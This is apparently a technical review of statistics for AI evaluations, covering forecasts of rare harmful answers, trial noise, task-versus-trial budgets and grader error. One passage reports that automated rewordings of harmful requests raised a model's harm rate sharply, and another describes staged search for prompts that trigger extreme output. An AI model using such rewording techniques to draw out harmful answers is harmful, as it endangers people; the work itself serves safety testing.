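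In simulations with ten measurements per task and either 200 or 2,000 tasks, these intervals covered extreme percentiles well. Jochmans and Weidner's analytic correction improved coverage below the 99th percentile, but further out its intervals shrank towards zero width and missed the true value. A bootstrap can't produce a score above the highest in the data, so at the 99.9th percentile of 200 tasks nearly every resample gives the same few values. However, the main simulations used a power-law tail with γ of 0.25, so they are encouraging for data such as firms' productivity but provide little evidence about harm rates.

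### Forecasting the worst prompts from ten scores

No evaluation suite is large enough to contain the worst of the prompts that a deployed model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the ten highest rates in the suite:

1. Convert each prompt's harm rate p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the ith highest of n as one that a share i/(n + 1) of prompts would reach.
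3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a rate.

If the line is right, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm rate of at least 0.0045%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.67%. The values of −ln p are 10 and 5, so the factor is two. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach 8%, and one in 100,000 should reach 29%.

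Converting the rates to ψ also removes the ceiling at 1. On the ψ scale, the far tail of a Beta distribution of rates becomes a straight line of this kind. The forecast can still be wrong if the suite doesn't reach that part of the tail.

The main tests used generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. Forecasts made from 900 prompts for the worst prompt among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual rate in 86% of cases. The misses must have been large, because the average error was a factor of 16 in nearly the same setting (1,000 prompts to 90,000). For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

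Most of these tests have almost no trial noise, because they calculate the probability that the model would give one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it, instead of sampling answers. Like Miller's multiple-choice probabilities, these are true rates, and each takes a single pass through the model. But they cover a much narrower event than harm in general, since a model can give the same information in many other words. The method's accuracy in these tests shows that the extrapolation can work when the rates are known. It is harder when an evaluator has to estimate the rates from a few sampled answers.

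In the Beta(1, 99) suite, noise in the measured rates raises the forecast. A line through the true 99th and 99.9th percentiles predicts 9.5% for the 99.99th, close to the actual 8.9%. The same calculation on measured rates gives 9.9% with 1,000 trials per prompt, 13% with 100, and 21% with 20.

A smaller experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* did use repeated sampling, with 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where harm was especially rare. An answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest rate in the evaluation set. When no evaluation prompt produced harmful answers more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

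This comparison is good evidence for prompts that often produce harmful answers. At a true rate of 50%, 100 answers give a standard error of 5 points, which is small relative to the rate. The comparison is weaker evidence about rare harm, because its "actual" rates came from the same kind of sampling. If all 10,000 prompts had a true rate of 1%, the highest measured rate would usually be 6% or 7%, and a forecast that matched it would be six or seven times the true rate.

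### How the straight line fails

The forecast did worse in later tests, even without trial noise. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, using the calculated probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

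They divide the forecast's error into several parts. One is chance variation in the top scores, which tends to make a ten-point forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its average probability on a logarithmic scale is nearer one in 1,800, so the fitted line rises too steeply. This is consistent with the original results, where only about a third of the forecasts for the worst misuse prompt were too low.

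Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the tail on the ψ scale is heavier than a straight line implies, and too high if it is lighter. The most serious problem is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the evaluation. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A suite of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about 18. No method can forecast their effect from the other prompts unless the two kinds are related.

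Trial noise also affects the forecast, usually pushing it up. A missing kind of prompt pushes it down, but an evaluator has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Because the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. That may make future models easier to assess, but it does not improve the estimate for an existing model.

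### Ten thousand answers per request

Instead of extrapolating, one can measure each rate well, as Angell and colleagues did with 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful requests. They did not try to trick the models. The table adds three models to the two mentioned earlier.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
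| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column roughly measures how many requests have a harm rate above one in 10,000, not the share of requests that are dangerous in normal use. A request with a harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

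The judge's mistakes also matter more at this scale. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes such mistakes far less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, no number of trials can measure a harm rate below the judge's error rate.

Even 10,000 answers leave a good deal of uncertainty about rare harm. Ten harmful answers give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. (Angell and colleagues print the upper end as ten times smaller, which must be a slip, since it would fall below the lower end.)

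Harm rates can be estimated with fewer answers by sampling from an altered version of the model that does harm more often, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The reduction was greatest for the rarest behaviour. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

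The comparison with ordinary sampling excludes requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, because a measured rate of zero gives nothing to compare. The weighted estimates go far below one in 10,000, down to five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Ordinary sampling could not feasibly confirm a rate that low, so it is safer to read the figure as "very rare" than as a measurement.

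Weighted estimates are also noisy, so the highest of many is partly luck. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Innocent-looking changes in wording moved the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%. Picking the worst of 25 estimates would exaggerate such changes, but when they sampled the worst rewordings again without weighting, the results agreed with the estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

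A suite with one wording per request can miss most of the upper tail, no matter how many trials it runs. The meaning of the 99th percentile also depends on the choice of task, since the percentile over requests in their original wording is a different quantity from the percentile over everything users might type.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance that the worst of N others would have a harm rate above a threshold x. If a share F(x) of prompts is at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − F(x)^N. The predictions were close, but if the split was random across rewordings, the test was easier than predicting harm rates for new requests, because most original requests had rewordings in both parts.

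This formula is very sensitive to noise in the tail. With N = 1,000 and F(x) = 0.999, the chance is 63%. If noise lowers the measured F(x) to 0.998, the chance rises to 86%. The method also doesn't extend the measured distribution, so it assigns zero probability to exceeding the highest rate in the evaluation set.

A third approach searches for rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) repeatedly keep the prompts with the most extreme responses and generate similar ones, while tracking what share of all prompts each stage represents. If two stages each keep the top tenth and 30% of the final set crosses the threshold, the estimated share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method works on commercial models and needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive output.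 The researchers use greedy decoding to avoid trial noise, since with random sampling each stage would also keep some prompts whose responses were extreme only by chance. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate rates in real use.

### Which percentiles a suite can support

Even with perfect measurements, the number of prompts limits how far into the tail an evaluator can estimate. The middle column of the next table gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance that the highest true rate in the suite reaches the percentile. With fewer prompts, an evaluator can't put a 95% upper limit on the percentile without assuming a shape for the tail. The last column gives the number that puts ten prompts above the percentile, as in Morozov's example, which is a safer basis for an estimate.

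| Percentile | Prompts for an upper limit | Prompts for ten above it |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 | 200 |
| 99th | 299 | 1,000 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 99.99th | 29,956 | 100,000 |

As a rough guide, each prompt needs enough trials that one at the percentile of interest would produce about 50 harmful answers. This takes 500 trials if the harm rate at that percentile is 10%, 5,000 if it is 1% and 50,000 if it is 0.1%. Even with that many trials, the measured 95th percentile would be about a quarter too high and the 99th about a third too high in the worst case, where all prompts have the same rate. The error is much smaller when prompts differ as much as in the Beta(1, 99) suite.

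By this guide, 500 prompts are enough to estimate the 95th percentile, but 20 trials per prompt are far too few to estimate any percentile of rare harm. Data of this size can show that one prompt in twenty causes harm more than half the time, but can't distinguish a 95th percentile of 1% from one of 3%. The data from Angell and colleagues, with 313 prompts and 10,000 trials, are enough to estimate the 95th percentile if it is above about 0.5%, and just enough to put an upper limit on the 99th.

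A good estimate of a 99th-percentile harm rate near 1% would take 1,000 prompts with 5,000 trials each, or five million answers. Weighted sampling could reduce this to between 250,000 and 500,000. For the 99.99th percentile, most evaluators will have to extrapolate, and they should report the result as a forecast that depends on the shape of the tail.

An evaluator who needs only an upper limit on the share of prompts with high harm rates can use the earlier bound from the mean, which needs much less data. If 3,000 independently drawn prompts each get one answer and none of the answers is harmful, then at most 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% or more, with 95% confidence.

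## How much noise current suites carry, and whether trials keep pace with tasks

Few evaluators can run thousands of trials per task, but answering questions about the middle of the distribution takes far fewer. The number required depends on the number of tasks and on the size of the trial noise relative to the real differences between tasks.

### Noise measured in 2025 and 2026

Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that trial noise usually outweighs the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from trial noise was typically more than twice as large, so its variance was more than four times as large. Noise can still make up less than four-fifths of the variance in one model's scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels most of the true differences between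 questions. Trial noise is independent in the two models, so its variances add. On Wang's Beta curve, noise is half of one model's single-run variance, and the paired comparison has a four-to-one ratio if the two models' true rates have a correlation of 0.75. Only the trial noise variance can be converted from the paired comparison to a single model, where it is half as large if both models are equally noisy.

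*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined three models with two sets of agent software, each at two temperatures. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Batching and rounding on the servers change a model's output even at temperature zero, where in theory it would repeat itself exactly. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero and 0.7 to 1.5 at the usual settings.

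The reported results for DeepSWE-preview are 34.4% of tasks solved in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% solved in all five (pass^5). An agent that always solved or always failed each task would have the same value for all three, so the gaps come from trial noise. A Beta distribution of per-task success rates that roughly reproduces these results has an intraclass correlation of about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the stronger Devstral-2.

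In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculated intraclass correlations from 64 trials per question on GAIA, a benchmark of general agent tasks, and FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The lowest was 0.30, for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it got 6.6% of answers right.

A higher intraclass correlation doesn't always mean a more consistent model. On the same level, GPT-5's correlation was 0.63, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as an improvement in consistency, but their figures imply that the noise variance rose from about 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.09 for GPT-5. The correlation increased because GPT-5 solved some tasks reliably but not others, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly all.

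Their estimates also fall as the number of trials increases, from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but a simpler explanation is that their formula uses the variance of the task averages as the true variance, without subtracting the noise left in those averages. With T trials, this adds 1/T to the ratio of true variance to noise variance. Working back from the 64-trial figures for GPT-5 gives two-trial estimates of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.69 on the three levels, exactly the values they report. Their advice to run at least 32 trials on complex tasks therefore comes partly from this flaw in the formula. Cochran's correction would remove the bias with only two trials, although an estimate from the 26 hardest questions would still be imprecise.

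In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts that most people find easy. The prompts come in families of four similar versions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, but had a 92.4% chance of getting all 16 answers right when asked each of the four prompts in a family four times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 68.7% and 18.6%.

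Astra's chance of answering the same prompt correctly four times was 97.5%, almost as high as for a single try, so little of its drop comes from trial noise and most comes from requiring success on four different prompts. Flash-Lite's chance of answering the same prompt correctly four times was only 52.6%.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied the spread of scores across agent configurations instead of tasks. They varied the instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and model to get 432 configurations, and ran each five times on four scientific tasks. On the three tasks where they could measure this, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among serious attempts, and differences between reruns of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

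The next table includes estimates from Beta fits for SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's First Exam.

| Data | Intraclass correlation | Noise variance of one trial ÷ true variance |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Agent configurations | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| FRAMES, eight models | 0.50–0.74 | 0.4–1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | about 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | about 0.7 | 0.4 |
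| GAIA, three levels, GPT-5 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | about 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra | above 0.9 | about 0.1 or less |

In Jochmans and Weidner's simulations, the noise variance of one trial was five times the true variance, a higher ratio than any in this table. Most current suites are easier to correct in that respect, although measurements of rare harm are much noisier.

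### Tasks and trials in recent suites

Many studies still run each task once. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), for example, uses one baseline run per model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Studies that repeat tasks often run each one about five times. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of business-software engineering, uses five runs, as does *SWE-Marathon* (2026), whose 20 programming tasks have time limits of two to ten hours.

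The table compares these and earlier suites using the two ratios that must be small for the naive and corrected estimates.

| Data | Tasks (n) | Trials (m) | n/m² | n/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, single run | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, configurations | 432 | 5 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Kelly and colleagues, easy prompts | 544 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| CoworkerBench | 94 | 3 | 10 | 3.5 |
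| Jochmans and Weidner, simulations | 50–200 | 3–5 | 5.6–8.0 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, programming problems | 99 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues, business workflows | 507 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| *SWE-Marathon* | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Bank-World | 25 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 165 | 64 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
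| Wang, MATH500 | 500 | about 1,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Trials do not keep pace with tasks in these data. Suites with 20 or 25 tasks get five or eight trials per task, and suites with around 500 tasks often get no more than ten. With five trials per task, a 500-task suite has an n/m² of 20, and it would need 25 trials per task to match *SWE-Marathon*'s 0.8. The larger trial counts come mostly from studies of noise or reliability, not from ordinary benchmark reports.

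A low ratio can also mean that there are few tasks. With 20 tasks, the standard error of F(x) is about 8 percentage points where F(x) is 0.84, even without trial noise. The bias is small only relative to this large sampling error.

Some suites also have fewer usable trials than the table suggests. Wiedmann and colleagues gave no score to runs that didn't finish in time. Only 61.7% of runs finished on their RNA-folding task, which leaves about three scores per configuration instead of five. The corrections require missing trials to be unrelated to the results, which seems unlikely when an agent runs out of time.

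Evaluators usually repeat runs to get a more precise average, but the extra runs also give them better data on the distribution. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified that requires about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain in pass@1 and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. With 500 tasks, those run counts would bring n/m² to about 6 and 0.4, respectively.

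Whether there are enough trials depends on the noise level as well as the ratio n/m². The next table shows how often a naive 95% interval for F(1) contains the true F(1) when there are 500 tasks, their true values are standard normal, and the noise is normal.

| Trials per task | n/m² | Intraclass correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 28% | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 69% | 89% | 94% |
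| 20 | 1.25 | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Ten trials are nearly enough for a consistent agent but far too few for an erratic one. These figures are a guide only for smooth scores, because pass-or-fail scoring adds error by limiting an agent's average to a fixed set of values.

### Why more tasks can give worse intervals

Suppose a developer expands a suite but keeps five trials per task, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5. In the normal example, the true F(1) is 0.841, but the naive estimate averages 0.819 at any number of tasks. A typical 95% interval is 0.74–0.89 with 100 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, it narrows to 0.812–0.827 and no longer includes the true value. Coverage falls from 91% to under 1%.

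The estimate itself improves, with its typical error falling from 0.044 to 0.022. The remaining error is nearly all bias, so adding tasks would barely reduce it. The harm comes from reporting a narrow interval around the wrong value. A jackknife would leave a bias of only about 0.004, so its intervals would stay reliable until the suite had many thousands of tasks.

Wang shows the same effect with real answers. With five answers per question on MATH500, an uncorrected estimate of the true variance in the difference between two models had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. With the noise subtracted, the error shrank as the number of questions grew.

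### Splitting a fixed budget

An evaluator who can pay for B trials in total has to choose between more tasks and more trials per task, since n = B/m. Mustahsan and colleagues give the answer for an average score. Its variance is

true variance / n + noise variance / B

The second term is the same for every split, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible and run each once.

For the distribution, the naive F(x) has a bias of c/m and a sampling variance of v/n, where c and v don't depend on the split. Its mean squared error is

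c²/m² + vm/B

As m grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when m³ = 2c²B/v, so the best number of trials grows as B^(1/3) and the number of tasks as B^(2/3).

After a correction, the remaining bias is of order 1/m^(3/2) or smaller. If it is d/m^(3/2), the first term becomes d²/m³, and the best number of trials grows like B^(1/4). When each score averages independent trials and the noise is smooth, the remaining bias is of order 1/m², and the best number of trials grows more slowly, like B^(1/5).

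| Aim | Trials per task grow like | Ten times the budget means |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | No growth | 10 times the tasks |
| Naive distribution | B^(1/3) | 2.2 times the trials, 4.6 times the tasks |
| Corrected distribution | B^(1/4) | 1.8 times the trials, 5.6 times the tasks |

These rates give the most accurate estimate. Intervals have correct coverage only if the number of trials grows slightly faster, so that the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error.

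The next table applies the calculation to the naive F(1) in the normal example, with 2,500 trials and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks × trials | Bias | Standard error | Typical error | 95% interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | −0.081 | 0.009 | 0.082 | under 1% |
| 500 × 5 | −0.022 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 75% |
| 250 × 10 | −0.012 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 92% |
| 125 × 20 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 95% |

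Under the formula, the best split is about eight trials on each of 310 tasks, but anything from five to ten trials per task is almost as accurate. Ten trials give an interval with coverage much closer to its nominal level than five do. The best number of trials per task would be about 14 with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, and about five with 0.7. An evaluator who also wants a precise average has to compromise, because cutting the number of tasks from 2,500 to 125 more than triples the standard error of the average.

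Many benchmarks have a fixed list of tasks, so an evaluator who has used them all should spend any spare budget on more trials.

### Errors that repeat in every trial

The budget calculation assumes that noise is independent across trials, but a strict grader makes the same kind of error every time. Suppose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that F(x) = x, and the grader lowers every score by 0.05. Without trial noise, the naive estimate of F(x) is x + 0.05, both for the full set of trials and for each half, because the same grader marked them all. The jackknife therefore returns 2(x + 0.05) − (x + 0.05) = x + 0.05, which leaves the error in place. The analytic correction doesn't remove it either, because it estimates noise from the variation between trials, and this error doesn't vary.

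Some grader errors affect individual tasks, as when a grader rejects a valid answer format that only one task calls for, or favours the style a model uses on another. These errors widen the spread between tasks, and because they repeat in every trial, the corrections leave them in as if they were real differences. The corrected distribution describes the rates this grader would give after unlimited trials.

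Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, measured both kinds of error, although on company documents and not AI benchmarks. Seven language models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings calls on 13 qualities, such as sentiment and clarity. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others across the board, and 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular texts. (This last part is a residual, so it also includes rerun noise.)

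The average shares show how much a few graders could distort a distribution. The table treats the graders as random draws from a larger population of models.

| Graders averaged | True standard deviation overstated by | Typical shift of all scores, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.57 |
| 7 | 6% | 0.37 |

Averaging steadies the ranking of texts more than the level of their scores, as Boustanifar and Mansouri also found. This is a problem when counting tasks above a fixed cut-off, because a shift of a third of a standard deviation can move many tasks across it. Agreement also depended heavily on what the models were scoring, and clear instructions alone didn't guarantee it. The share of variance common to all seven models was 74% for sentiment but only 4% for a measure of specific language, even though that measure had an explicit counting rule.

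Prompts and agent software can have similar effects. Messing reanalysed results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, for 17 models and six sets of agent software. The effect of the software varied between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and software, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. *BC-Bench* also computes its intervals from the variation between its five runs, so they leave out the same sources of error.

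In a separate test, Messing computed 95% intervals using one AI judge and one prompt on Chatbot Arena data, which record people's preferences between two models' answers. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around that judge's own average.

A slow server or a faulty tool can lower many scores in one run. If this happens in one half of the trials, the jackknife removes none of the effect on the average, to a first approximation. The evaluator can check the run totals for such faults. If tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the average score between runs should be the square root of (noise variance of one trial / n). A larger spread suggests that something affected many tasks together.

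For Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the Beta fits predict a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.1 to 1.2 for Devstral-2. The observed values were 1.5 and 1.1, so the data show no sign of a large fault limited to particular runs. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and this comparison would not detect a fault present in every run.

### Varying graders and prompts

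Using several graders helps most when the evaluator assigns them at random. If each task has five trials, for example, the evaluator draws a grader from a pool for each answer instead of using one grader throughout. Differences between graders then vary from trial to trial, so the jackknife and the other corrections can treat them as noise and remove them. This needs no extra grading per trial, but each trial becomes noisier, so each task may need more trials. The corrected scores also reflect the pool's average verdict instead of one grader's, and the corrections can't remove a mistake that the whole pool makes.

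Grading each answer with several judges costs more but gives a steadier score. In Messing's analysis of 141 safety responses, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error of the average by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the reduction came from adding judges, but for multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key, adding questions helped most. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor to find out which ones matter in a given evaluation.

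The same approach works for prompts if the evaluator wants to measure performance across wordings. Each trial can use a different wording of the task, and the jackknife should put different wordings in each half. If both halves contain the same wordings, the jackknife will count differences between wordings as real differences between tasks.

Kelly and colleagues' results show how much testing a single version of a prompt can miss. Among their 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, a weakness that more runs of another version would not have revealed. The versions also change details such as names or picture layouts, so they test more than wording. An evaluator interested only in one exact prompt should keep it fixed.

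### Graders that make systematic mistakes

A pool of graders can still be wrong on average. Suppose a grader passes a wrong answer with probability α and rejects a right one with probability β, independently each time. A task with true rate p then has a long-run measured rate of

q = α + (1 − α − β)p

If the grader passes a fraction α of wrong answers and fails a fraction β of correct ones, measured pass rates are squeezed into the range from α to 1 − β. Grader error therefore narrows the distribution, while trial noise widens it. If β is 2%, a task that the model always solves has a measured rate of 98% and passes 20 trials in a row only 67% of the time. If half the tasks in a suite are perfectly reliable, only about a third of the suite will be reliable tasks that pass all 20 trials. Running more trials will not raise the measured rate of these tasks to 99%.

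The same error rate does less damage if it comes from a wrong answer key on 2% of tasks. Those tasks always fail and the others are unaffected, so the share of tasks showing 20 passes falls from 50% to 49%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how common errors are and whether they occur at random or on particular tasks.

Hand-labelled answers can provide this information. If α and β are the same for every task, the evaluator can recover the true rate, or any quantile, from

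p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β)

Suppose people label 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones, and the grader passes 4 of the wrong ones and rejects 20 of the right ones. The estimates are 2% for α and 10% for β, and a measured quantile of 0.80 becomes 0.89. But 20 errors in 200 are compatible with a β from about 6% to 15%, which puts the corrected quantile between 0.85 and 0.94. Narrowing this range requires more labels, not more tasks. The evaluator should apply the trial-noise correction first, because the formula refers to long-run rates.

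The labels should cover many tasks, since errors are often specific to a task. Kelly and colleagues started with 251 families that people found easy and removed 115 after checking for ambiguous prompts, wrong answer keys, grading problems and versions that changed the task. They had selected prompts that models sometimes failed, which probably made faulty ones more common. Without the check, many of the tasks that looked hardest could have been benchmark errors.

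They also had a second AI model review the answers marked wrong in the final results. It judged that about 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, might be correct. Such a review can't find wrong answers that the grader marked correct. To estimate how many tasks a model solves reliably, the evaluator also needs to check a sample of the answers marked correct.
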